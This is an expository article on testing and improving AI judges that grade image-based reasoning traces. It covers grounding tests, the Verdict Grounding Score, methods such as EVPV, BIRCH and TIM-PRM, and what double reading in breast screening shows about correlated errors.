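If a judge misreads bar B, it needs better vision. A developer could use a stronger model or let the judge enlarge parts of the image, but reordering its instructions will not help it read the bar. If the judge reads the bar correctly and ignores the result, the developer needs to change how it reaches a verdict, for example by making it write down its own reading before it sees the trace. Zou and colleagues took a similar approach by changing the judging procedure, while Park and colleagues retrained the judge.

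The wrong fix can make a judge worse. Suppose a judge often misreads 55 as 45, but its developer thinks it is anchoring on the trace and tells it to trust its own reading instead. Whenever the judge misreads the bar, it will still accept trace 1, and it will now also reject traces that correctly say 55.

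## How to test whether a verdict depends on the image

Before deciding how to fix a judge, a developer needs to know whether it uses the image at all. The usual evidence is accuracy on a preference benchmark, a collection of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. But a judge can score well from the text alone, because the answer that fits the image is often also better written or more detailed.

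In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained judges on three collections of this kind, with and without the images. Judges that never saw an image, in training or in testing, were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than judges that did. On one collection, they picked the better answer in 99.5% of pairs. Its makers had produced the rejected answers by adding false details to correct ones, and those details often had nothing to do with the question, so a judge could learn to reject irrelevant description. Such shortcuts failed on other data. Judges trained with images averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the collection they had trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

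### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 answer pairs for each of four tasks. Three involve generating or editing images. The fourth, multimodal reasoning, compares solutions to questions about images, so it is the closest of the four to judging reasoning traces.

| Judge | Accuracy, multimodal reasoning | Average of the four tasks |
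|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |

*MJ1*, a small judge trained for the purpose, later reached 77.0%. Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90%, but the way they selected pairs for the benchmark widens the gap between humans and AI judges. They removed pairs on which the human annotators disagreed strongly, which raises the human figure. For the three image-generation tasks, they also removed pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, which probably lowers the judges' figures.

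The accuracies don't show what the judges relied on. In some reasoning pairs, one solution included images and the other was only text. GPT-5 chose correctly in 88.2% of the pairs where the solution with images was better, and in 38.9% of those where the text-only solution was better. If a larger share of the pairs had been of the first kind, GPT-5 would have scored higher without checking anything more carefully.

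Such a benchmark can still help a developer choose a judge. When Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight answers on other tests, the judges with higher benchmark accuracy tended to pick better answers (the correlation was above 0.8). But a judge that chooses well because of habits that happen to work on familiar data may miss the error when an answer misreads a chart and describes it fluently.

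### Blank and swapped images

A more direct test is to change the image but not the text. The weakest version replaces the image with a blank one. If the verdict on trace 1 stays the same without the chart, the judge probably did not need it.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black or unrelated one. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. An answer that gets 9 with its own image and 5 with a black one has lost 4 of the 8 points it could lose, or 50%.

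| Judge | Share of possible drop, black image | Share of possible drop, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% |
| Average of all judges | 28.7% | 51.6% |

The Claude figures are for the models with extended reasoning switched on. The drop in GPT-5.1's score for a black image is small even compared with the score's random variation. Harmless changes to the image, which should not have affected the score, moved it by about 13% of the possible range.

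Abstaining may be a reasonable response to a black image, so a test that forces a judge to give a score may be unfair. Lee and colleagues checked this by giving three judges the option not to score. GPT-5 mini used the option in 17% of cases and, in the rest, penalised missing information even less than before.

In Khanbayov and Kurban's GroundJudge test, by contrast, the four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image but only 57% when given an image from another question. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that these judges reacted more to whether an image was present than to what it showed. A judge could pass the blank-image test without reading a chart by following a simple rule, such as rejecting any answer that comes without a usable image.

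But the judges differed widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 90% of its verdicts for a blank image and 33% for a wrong one. On charts, the other three proprietary judges changed slightly more verdicts for the wrong image (65%) than for the blank one (61%). The four general-purpose open-weight judges also changed more for a wrong image (41%) than for a blank one (24%).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 thus reacted more to a blank image in one test and more to a wrong image in the other. The tests measure different things, a changed verdict and a lower score, but the choice of wrong image may matter too. A swap is harder to notice when the images are similar. For a question about a bar chart, a second bar chart is less obviously wrong than a photograph of a dog.

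A judge that often changes its verdict when the image is swapped may still be poor at catching perceptual errors. It can reject a trace because the chart shows car sales instead of fruit prices, yet be unable to tell whether bar B stands at 45 or 55. Blanking the image puts an upper limit on how much the image adds to the judge's accuracy. If blanking changes only 5% of verdicts, the image adds at most 5 percentage points.

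Some verdicts also change for no good reason, so these tests need a control. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) used a change of wording as its control, comparing the effect of adding an image with that of deleting one paragraph from the judge's instructions. The paper argues that irrelevant images destabilise judges without informing them.

### Editing the image to make a false claim true

The strongest of these tests changes only the detail that the trace describes. Trace 1 puts bar B at 45, but the chart shows 55. Redrawing the bar at 45 makes trace 1 correct, so a judge that checks the chart should reject the trace with the original chart and accept it with the edited one. Because the two charts are otherwise the same, the judge cannot succeed by noticing a mismatch in topic.

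As a control, Khanbayov and Kurban also re-encode the original image, which changes the file but not what it shows. They call the difference between the two rates of change the Verdict Grounding Score:

*Verdict Grounding Score = share of verdicts that change after a truth-changing edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding*

If a judge changes its verdict in 50 of 100 cases after the edit and in 4 of 100 after the re-encoding, its score is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. The score measures use of the image, not accuracy. A judge that always gives the wrong verdict also scores 1, because its verdict changes whenever the correct one does.

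Across the nine judges and four datasets, the truth-changing edits altered 41% of verdicts on average, while the re-encodings altered 3.8%. To check whether the judges were reacting to traces left by the editing software, the researchers also used it to edit irrelevant parts of the image. Using these edits as the control instead of the re-encodings changed the scores of eight judges by only 0.025 on average.

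### Why a low score can be misleading

Khanbayov and Kurban show that a low score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. Suppose a judge reads bar B as 50 on both the original chart and the edited one. It rejects trace 1 both times because the trace gives the value as 45. The verdict depends entirely on the judge's reading of the chart, but the test records no change, just as it would for a judge that ignored the image.

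If the image affects the verdict only through the judge's reading of the relevant detail, an edit can change the verdict only by changing that reading. The score therefore cannot exceed the share of edits that change the reading. This limit holds whether the judge failed to make out the redrawn bar or its expectations overrode what it saw, so the dispute over what happens inside the model does not affect it.

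Khanbayov and Kurban then show how to estimate what the score leaves out, using the visual-error detection rate. The derivation has three steps:

1. With the original chart, the judge scores a correct trace (B at 55) and trace 1 (B at 45). It prefers the correct trace if it reads the bar as 55, and otherwise has no reason to. The detection rate is therefore the share of original images that it reads correctly.
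2. With the edited chart, trace 1 is true. The verdict on trace 1 changes if the judge reads the redrawn bar as 45. The share of verdicts that change is therefore the share of edited images that it reads correctly, and the Verdict Grounding Score is that share minus the harmless-change rate.
3. Subtracting one share from the other gives the fall in reading accuracy after the edit:

*fall in reading accuracy = visual-error detection rate − Verdict Grounding Score − harmless-change rate*

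For InternVL3-8B on ChartQA, this is 0.66 − 0.29 − 0.00 = 0.37. The judge seems to read 66% of the original charts correctly but only 29% of the edited ones.

The result assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim. It also assumes that the text contains no clue to which trace is correct, that the judge scores both traces by the same rule, and that the judge never misreads the original as exactly the planted value, for example by reading 55 as 45. Finally, any randomness in the judge must be the same for each version of the image, which Khanbayov and Kurban could not check for the proprietary judges.

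A fall from 66% to 29% is surprisingly large for an edit that redraws one bar, and part of it may come from how the two rates are counted. The detection rate counts any difference between two scores, while a verdict changes only if a score crosses the pass mark. If the pass mark is 6 and the score for trace 1 rises from 3 to 5 after the edit, the edit counts as detected but the trace still fails. Khanbayov and Kurban found this effect in Llama 3.2 Vision on the map questions, where the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 and no verdict changed.

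Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that judges simply fail to detect the edits. If they do, larger edits should change more verdicts. The researchers redrew chart bars by different amounts for four open-weight judges, and for three of them the score did not rise with the size of the edit. For the fourth, the rise was statistically significant but slight. So the 0.37 is better understood as the share of cases in which, for reasons still unknown, the verdict failed to follow a detail that the judge could otherwise use.

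The Verdict Grounding Score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. Khanbayov and Kurban had seen this pattern before they worked out the theory, so they wrote down a prediction for a judge they had not yet tested, Qwen3-VL-8B. The prediction held on all four datasets. On the two larger datasets, the median fall in reading accuracy was 0.31. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest average score, 0.70.

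### False alarms

A low Verdict Grounding Score can lead a developer to discard a judge that does use the image. To check for this, Khanbayov and Kurban compare the judge's detection rate with the 50% expected from guessing. If the text contains no clue to the planted error, a judge that detects more than 50% must be getting some information from the image, whatever its score. They count a score below 0.20 with a detection rate above 50% as a false alarm, which happened in six of the 36 combinations.

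| Judge | Dataset | Cases | Verdict Grounding Score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | ScienceQA maps | 22 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 71% |
| InternVL3 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 58% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 56% |
| InternVL3 | MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 51% |

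Only the top two rows are convincing. With about 100 cases, a judge that guesses without ties can easily reach a detection rate of 59%, and 56% on MathVista is only nine of 16 cases. One open-weight judge detected 60% of the errors on HallusionBench without an image. The results in the other four rows may still be false alarms, since frequent ties would push the rate for guessing below 50%, but the data do not establish that they are.

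The Llama judge's low score reflects a real weakness, so it isn't a false alarm either. The judge gave the false capital the same verdict whether the map refuted or confirmed it. It clearly uses some information from the maps, because it always scored the correct capital above the false one. A developer could therefore use it to rank answers, but the low score is a fair warning for anyone who relies on its verdicts to accept or reject single answers.

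### Limits of the evidence

The main results come from two datasets, ChartQA and HallusionBench. People checked 50 edits from each and found all of them valid. The questions from HallusionBench and MathVista have yes/no answers, so a judge that misreads the original value must read the planted one. This violates an assumption behind the formula for the fall in reading accuracy, and the formula therefore does not hold as stated for those two datasets. ChartQA is the only large dataset where it could hold.

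Clues in the text are another problem, and removing them from the map questions cut that dataset from 48 cases to 22.

Editing ordinary photographs was even harder. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to recolour objects in pictures from GQA, a collection of everyday scenes. They had decided in advance that human reviewers must accept 95% of the edits. After seven rounds of improvements, reviewers accepted only 70%, so the researchers left GQA out. In 16 of the 30 failures, people could not see the colour change. In seven others, the scene contained a second object of the same kind, and in the remaining seven, people could not recognise the edited object as the one named.

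There is also no evidence that the score predicts which answers a judge will select. VisualPRM had the second-highest average Verdict Grounding Score, but it chose a trace with a visual error for 42% of the ChartQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.04 on those charts, but it chose such a trace for 11% of the questions. The detection rate was no better a predictor. Judges with higher detection rates tended to select more traces with visual errors on charts and fewer on maps, but with eight judges both patterns could be due to chance.

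*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty of editing photographs by using a simulator. A simple program moves a figure through a grid of rooms, and the judge sees pictures of the run and decides whether the figure completed its task. The researchers change one thing in the simulated world so that the same actions end in failure. The simulator redraws the pictures and determines the correct verdict, so no one has to check whether an edit worked. However, grid worlds are far simpler than photographs.

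These results show why a test must include clean cases: a judge that rejects most failed runs may also reject most successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91.7% of the failed runs but accepted only 25% of the successful ones. GPT-5.4 rejected 50% and accepted 75%. On a larger set of 432 matched pairs, GPT-5.4 told the successful run from the failed one in 32.2% of pairs and Claude in 8.8%. A judge can also be unreliable when its verdicts are stable. In another task, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts however the pictures were arranged, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs.

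To test how much of the problem was vision, Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 a text description of the simulated world instead of pictures. Its success rate on 98 pairs rose from 46.9% to 76.5%. Reading the pictures was therefore a large part of its difficulty, but even without them it still failed on almost a quarter of the pairs.

### An audit procedure

A developer can combine these tests into one audit, using images and traces from the task the judge will actually perform:

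1. Collect correct traces, and make a copy of each with one planted misreading. Have people who don't know where the errors are check both versions against the image. About 400 pairs are enough to measure a rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, while 100 give a margin of about 10.
2. Have the judge accept or reject every trace with the original image. Report the share of flawed traces it rejects together with the share of clean traces it rejects.
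3. Compare the judge's scores for the two versions of each trace, and count wins, ties and losses separately. Repeat this without the image. If the detection rate is no higher with the image than without it, the audit has found no evidence that the judge looks.
4. Re-encode each image and count how many verdicts change.
5. Where possible, edit each image so that the planted claim becomes true, and have people confirm that the edit is visible. The judge should now accept the flawed trace and reject the formerly correct one. Calculate the Verdict Grounding Score, but report it only alongside the detection rate.
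6. If the detection rate is high and the Verdict Grounding Score is low, look at the raw scores. If they move in the right direction after the edit without crossing the pass mark, try a different pass mark and check it on new traces. If they don't move, ask the judge several times what the edited image shows, to tell misreading from anchoring.

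## Judges that check visual claims separately

When a judge gives a trace one overall score, sound reasoning can hide a misread value. Several newer judges therefore split the trace into visual claims and inferences. They establish what the image shows, compare the claims with it, and then check whether the inferences follow from the claims. The two wrong traces about the bar chart would fare as follows:

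| | Values claimed for A, B, C | Values the judge reads | Claims | Inference that C is tallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 40, 45, 50 | 40, 55, 50 | B is wrong | Follows from the claims |
| Trace 2 | 40, 55, 50 | 40, 55, 50 | All correct | Does not follow |

The judge rejects both traces and can identify the step that failed. But its verdicts depend on its own reading of the chart. If it also read B as 45, trace 1 would pass both checks.

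### Reading the image once

The method that Wang, Guan and colleagues propose, EVPV (Explicit Visual Premise Verification), has a separate model read the image without seeing the trace. It has five steps:

1. The answering model adds to each step of its trace the visual fact that the step relies on, such as "bar B stands at 45", or marks the step as not visual.
2. A second model, the extractor, receives only the image and the question. It lists measurements, relations and the way parts fit together, and gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1.
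3. A program compares the two lists. If a claimed number differs from the extractor's by less than 15% of the claimed value, its support equals the extractor's confidence. Otherwise its support is 0, as it is when the extractor lists no matching fact.
4. The program combines the support for all claims into one reliability score, *r*. This is their geometric mean, so one unsupported claim pulls it close to 0.
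5. An ordinary judge scores each step from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies the scores of the visual steps by a gate:

*gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (r − 0.5)))*

Suppose the extractor reads the bars as 40, 55 and 50, each with a confidence of 0.9. Trace 1's value of 45 for B is too far off to get any support, so *r* falls to about 0.01 and the gate to 0.007. If the ordinary judge gave every step 0.9, the three readings now score almost 0, while the inference still scores 0.9. A correct trace keeps about 98% of its score for each reading, so it would win a best-of-N selection.

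The 15% tolerance is too wide for this chart. A trace that put B at 48 would pass, although 48 is less than 50 and leads to the wrong answer. The gate also moves scores towards neutral instead of marking steps as wrong. If the ordinary judge had already caught the misreading and scored it −0.9, the gate would raise that score to almost 0 and weaken a correct rejection.

Wang, Guan and colleagues tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench, where people have labelled each step as right or wrong. They report macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and gives equal weight to right and wrong steps. Adding EVPV raised the overall scores of all six general-purpose judges by 0.7 to 6.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 67.1 to 68.6. A step judge they trained to work with EVPV scored 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM.

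The general-purpose judges' gains more likely came from the extractor's list of facts, which they also received as text, than from the gate. The gate multiplies a score by a positive number, which never changes the score's sign, so it cannot turn a "correct" verdict into an "incorrect" one.

In best-of-8 selection, the gate can change which answer wins. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent.

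| Answering model | Without selection | VisualPRM selects | EVPV's trained judge selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 37.2 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.4 | 50.7 | 55.2 |

EVPV's judge clearly outperformed VisualPRM only with the largest model. With the two smaller models, it did worse than VisualPRM on two of the six benchmarks.

EVPV takes little compute because the extractor runs once per question, however many answers the judge compares. But it relies on the visual claims declared in the answering model's output. In an audit of 1,780 steps, 5.9% of the steps that needed a visual fact had none declared, and the rate was 10.6% for the smallest model. The gate does not lower the scores of these steps, so a step that misreads the image can keep its full score.

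### Correcting the answers first

BIRCH, a method Zou and colleagues designed to counter informativeness bias (the preference for the more detailed answer), starts from the answers instead. The judge receives the image, the question and two answers, and corrects each answer against the image. If an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which aircraft model it is, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes why. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference, called an anchor, and picks the original answer that compares better with it.

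All eight judges improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The table gives results before and after BIRCH for three of them on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | Accuracy | Informativeness bias, in points | Accuracy when the better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 59.0 → 44.8 | 26.3% → 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 40.6 → 31.4 | 39.3% → 52.0% |
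| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 52.9 → 35.9 | 29.3% → 50.7% |

The bias fell by up to 17 points, but much of it remained. When the less informative answer was the better one, these judges still did no better than chance, or only slightly better. BIRCH also needs one extra pass through the model, which raised the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter judge.

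Zou and colleagues also tried having the judge answer the question itself before comparing the candidates. This reduced GPT-4o's bias to 48.9 points but lowered its accuracy slightly, to 65.1%. The judge often wrote a short answer, then rejected true details in a candidate because its own answer didn't mention them. In one case, it marked down a correct description of where street signs stood. Writing a general caption first did not help GPT-4o either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, these two methods each gained less than two points on this benchmark, while BIRCH gained 5.7.

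### Training on corrupted answers

Park and colleagues changed the judge's training instead of its procedure, and named the resulting judge Perception-Judge. Each training example contains an image, a question and three answers: a correct one, a copy with false visual details, and a copy that has false visual details and also has damaged reasoning. The judge has to rank them in that order. The main training set has about 3,000 examples.

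The training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The judge writes several verdicts on the same example, and training makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely. A perfect ranking earns 1, a ranking with two neighbouring answers swapped earns 2/3, a complete reversal earns 0, and the other two rankings earn 1/3. If four verdicts earn 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the average is 2/3, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

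When only the visual details were false, the trained judge failed in 14.3% of cases, compared with 23.5% for Flex-Judge, the model it started from. Errors attributed to misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors attributed to anchoring on the answer's text fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Training seems to have helped most where the judge could already read the image, although a single direct question separates the two causes only roughly.

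The test answers came from the same kind of editing as the training answers, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise edited text. Running the test without the images would show how much it relied on this. On ordinary answers, the visual corruptions contributed little. With 10,000 training examples per version, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.454 with ordinary preference pairs and to 0.458 with corrupted pairs. Ranking all three answers together raised it to 0.476.

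Perception-Judge separates perception from reasoning only in its training data. It therefore needs no extra computation when it grades, but it also produces no separate list of facts that a person could check.

### Asking questions about the image

Other judges gather evidence while they work through a trace. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that does this by querying a second vision-language model. For each step, the judge plans what to check, queries the second model if it needs visual evidence, compares the reply with the step and gives a verdict. One step added up a product's sales across four stores to get 571. The judge requested the four values, received 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirmed the total.

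The questions are open, such as "How tall is bar B?" rather than "Is bar B at 45?". The second model receives the image and the question but not the trace, so the value claimed in the trace can't influence its answer.

The table compares TIM-PRM with the models it started from. The second column gives each model's F1 score for finding the first wrong step in a trace.

| Judge | Labelling steps, macro-F1 | Finding the first wrong step, F1 |
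|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

The larger version of TIM-PRM labels steps barely better than its starting model, but it is much better at finding the first error in a trace. Kuang and colleagues also report a clear lead over VisualPRM, which scored 55.9 for labelling steps in their tests. Wang, Guan and colleagues report a score of 62.0 for VisualPRM on the same benchmark, which would put it level with TIM-PRM.

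It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from asking questions. Giving traces with errors ten times the weight in training raised the small version's score from 56.7 to 60.3. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model that answered its questions with a two-billion-parameter one lowered the score only to 58.6, and using an eight-billion-parameter one raised it slightly, to 60.7. Training a version the same way but without questions would isolate their effect.

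TIM-PRM uses its tool in about a fifth of steps. Wang, Guan and colleagues calculate that it would need about 17 questions to the second model for a set of eight answers with ten steps each, while EVPV would need one extraction.

TIM-PRM can inspect an image only by asking questions about it, but other systems use a wider range of tools. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to choose visual tools when it checks claims about scientific figures. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) uses a verifier that plans which checks to run, such as whether the points a model marked lie on the right object or whether a number is within 5% of the true value. That verifier already has the correct answer, so it suits training better than judging answers to new questions.

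Cropping and measuring images can help models solve visual problems much more accurately. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, let OpenAI's o3 run code to crop, enlarge and rotate images. o3's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 82.7% on puzzles made from natural images, and from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract puzzles. Extra computation may account for part of the gain, and nobody has shown that a judge would improve as much.

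### What the judge sees before it reads the image

These methods differ most in what the model has already seen when it commits to a reading of the image.

| Method | Seen before the reading, besides the image | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| EVPV | The original question | The list omits a fact that the trace needs |
| TIM-PRM | A query from a judge that has read the trace | The query takes a false claim for granted |
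| BIRCH | The question and both answers | The anchor copies a false claim |
| MJ1 | The question and both answers | The description repeats a false claim |
| Perception-Judge | The question and the answers it grades | No separate reading exists to check |

The judge in *MJ1* first describes the image, then extracts the claims from both answers, checks them against the description and scores the answers. But both answers are already part of its input, so they can influence the description even though the judge writes it first.

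Zou and colleagues give an example of copying in BIRCH. A bar chart showed that a TikTok user had 5,200 million likes, and one answer gave the number as 5.2 million. GPT-4o was supposed to correct the error, but it copied the figure into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. In another example, Llama 3.2 Vision was asked which country a map highlighted. It named New Zealand when answering on its own, but after it saw an answer that named Australia, its anchor gave both countries. Zou and colleagues count this as a success because the benchmark's human label marks that answer as better, but the example still shows how much a candidate's text can change a judge's reading.

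EVPV's extractor never sees the trace, so it cannot copy from it. For the same reason, it may leave out details needed to check the trace's claims, the same problem that made GPT-4o's own answers poor references. EVPV reduces this risk by training the extractor to list the facts needed for a solution, but an unusual solution may rely on other facts.

TIM-PRM's open questions are a sensible compromise because they direct the second model where to look without stating what it should find. But a question can still repeat an error from the trace being checked. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a trace that refers to a nonexistent "cylindrical hole" in a solid. If a judge asked how wide the hole was, the second model might well give a width. It would be safer to ask which holes, if any, the solid has.

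None of these studies measures how often a judge copies a false claim about an image that it would otherwise have read correctly. Researchers could measure this by having the same model read the same images with and without a false answer in its input. Until they do, the choice between BIRCH, which has better coverage, and EVPV, which is more independent, rests on examples and on benchmarks that mix many kinds of error.

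### Checking against a trusted description

If someone has already written a reliable description of the image, the judge can compare two texts instead of reading the image itself.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this with 209 puzzles made from natural images. GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description of each puzzle, which people checked and corrected. Five models then described and solved the puzzles, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each of their 1,045 descriptions matched the reference. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.2 might have favoured wording like its own, since it had drafted the references, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in 97.4% of cases.

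The results also show why judges need to check inferences separately. The three strongest models gave the wrong answer to 9–12% of the puzzles even when their descriptions were correct. The published percentages also imply that Claude Opus 5 failed the description check on 30 puzzles but solved 27 of them, so a judge that rejected every answer with a flawed description would have discarded 27 correct answers. The check counts any missing or misidentified object as a failure, so a judge grading answers also has to decide which details the answer depends on.

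Medical researchers use the same approach to grade AI-written radiology reports. *RadMatch* (2026) matches each finding in the AI's report with the findings in the radiologist's report and counts the discrepancies. The researchers compared the rankings based on these counts with radiologists' rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On one set of chest X-ray reports, *RadMatch* reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 reported between experts. On a harder set, it reached only 0.52. On body CT reports, it reached 0.53 for the total number of errors, compared with 0.69 between experts.

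A judge that compares reports must also separate serious differences from harmless ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses a language model to label each discrepancy between two reports as critical, significant or insignificant. Differences in style count as insignificant.

All of these comparisons require someone to have read the image correctly first. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule and the AI reports it, the comparison counts the AI's correct finding as a hallucination. If both overlook it, the comparison finds no error. The comparison also cannot grade the radiologist's report, because that report is the standard.

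*RadRef* (2026) tries to judge reports without a trusted reading of the image to compare them with, which brings back most of the difficulty of reading the image. Two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in two reports on each of 100 chest X-rays, one written by a radiologist and one by an AI. *RadRef* agreed with them about which report was better for 63.0% of the X-rays, or 68.5% with a different configuration, compared with about 50% for guessing.

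A trusted description of an image is most useful for a fixed test set, where a person can write it carefully once and the judge can reuse it to check thousands of answers. It's less practical for a user's new image, because a person who has to describe the image first could often answer the question directly.

### When the extracted facts are wrong

The main objection to separate checking is that one misreading can spoil every later step. If EVPV's extractor reads bar B as 45, it gives full support to trace 1 and none to the correct value of 55. Because *r* applies to the whole trace, the correct trace also loses credit for its readings of A and C. The extractor runs only once, so the same mistake affects every candidate answer, and generating more candidates will not help.

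Wang, Guan and colleagues tested how much false facts affect their trained judge. It scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench with the extractor's facts and 62.1 with no facts. When they scrambled the relations between the facts, it scored 59.8, lower than with no facts. When they altered a growing share of the facts at random, the scores fell steadily, but a few errors lowered them only slightly.

A human audit of the extractor on 534 problems found that about 18% of the facts it listed were wrong or unsupported by the image, and that it left out about 8% of the facts needed for a solution, including nearly 10% of the numerical ones. If such omissions were independent, a correct trace with three numerical claims would have at least one claim unsupported by the extracted facts about 26% of the time. EVPV treats a missing fact like a contradicted one, so *r* would fall to almost 0 in those cases.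 A neutral score for missing facts would avoid this, but would also penalize invented facts less.

BIRCH has a similar problem, because its instructions for the final comparison describe the anchor as "reliable and accurate" even when the judge has written a false one. GPT-5 rated the anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.4 on average, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original answers, so the anchors are usually an improvement. But the judge still has the image, and a better instruction would be to check it again wherever the anchor and an answer disagree. In the TikTok example, this would have prompted a second look, because the correct answer gave 5,200 million likes and the anchor gave 5.2 million.

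The experiments with altered facts probably understate the danger of shared errors. Random errors rarely match the mistake in a trace, so they mostly remove support for true claims. A real extractor is likely to misread the same small labels and crowded charts as the answering model, and if it makes the same mistake, it will confirm the false claim. The audit doesn't show how often this happens because it did not single out images that the answering model had misread. A developer could measure this by running the extractor on those images and counting how often it gives the same wrong value.

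## What a second independent reading adds

A second reading helps only with images that the first reader gets wrong and the second gets right. Its value therefore depends on how often both readers get the same images wrong, and breast-screening programmes have good data on this.

### What independence means

In an independent, or blinded, reading, neither reader sees the other's conclusion. Some papers on Dutch breast screening call a second reading "independent" even when the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. Statistical independence is a stronger condition. It requires that, once we know what the image really shows, learning that one reader erred does not change the probability that the other erred too.

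Two readers who can't see each other's answers can still make correlated errors, because the same cases may be hard for both. Suppose that 100 mammograms show a cancer, 50 of them obvious and 50 faint. Two radiologists each find all the obvious cancers and 60% of the faint ones, so both have a sensitivity of 80%. Even if chance alone decides which faint cancers each of them misses, they will both miss the same 8 cancers on average (40% × 40% of 50). If their errors were statistically independent over the whole set, they would both miss only 4 (20% × 20% of 100).

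The error correlation *r* measures this overlap. For two readers with the same sensitivity *s*, each misses a share 1 − *s* of the cancers, and chance alone would make both miss (1 − *s*)². If they missed exactly the same cancers, both would miss 1 − *s*, which is *s*(1 − *s*) more than chance. The correlation is the actual excess as a fraction of this largest possible excess:

*r = (share both miss − (1 − s)²) / (s(1 − s))*

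Rearranging gives the share that both miss:

*share both miss = (1 − s)² + r × s(1 − s)*

If each reading has a sensitivity of 80%, the chance that both readings miss is 4% when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5. In the example with faint cancers, that chance is 8%, so *r* is 0.25.

The same reasoning applies to false positives. Suppose each reader wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean images, and their false alarms have a correlation *q*. If either reader can raise the alarm, the combined rate is the sum of the two rates minus the overlap:

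*combined false-positive rate = 2f − (f² + q × f(1 − f))*

The table shows both results for readers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, when either can raise the alarm.

| Correlation (*r* and *q*) | Both miss the cancer | At least one finds it | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 10% |

Under this rule, the ideal pair would miss different cancers but raise false alarms about the same harmless shadows. If both readers had to flag an image before anyone acted, the reverse would be true. Two readers with uncorrelated errors would then flag just 1% of clean images but find only 64% of the cancers.

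### What second readers find in breast screening

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists blinded to each other's readings. If either radiologist flagged a mammogram, the programme recalled the woman for further tests.

| | First reader alone | Both readers |
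|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false positives, or about 6.5 false positives for each extra cancer. The first reader's ratio was 3.8. The extra cancers also tended to be less aggressive. Of the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest tumour grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some would never have caused harm.

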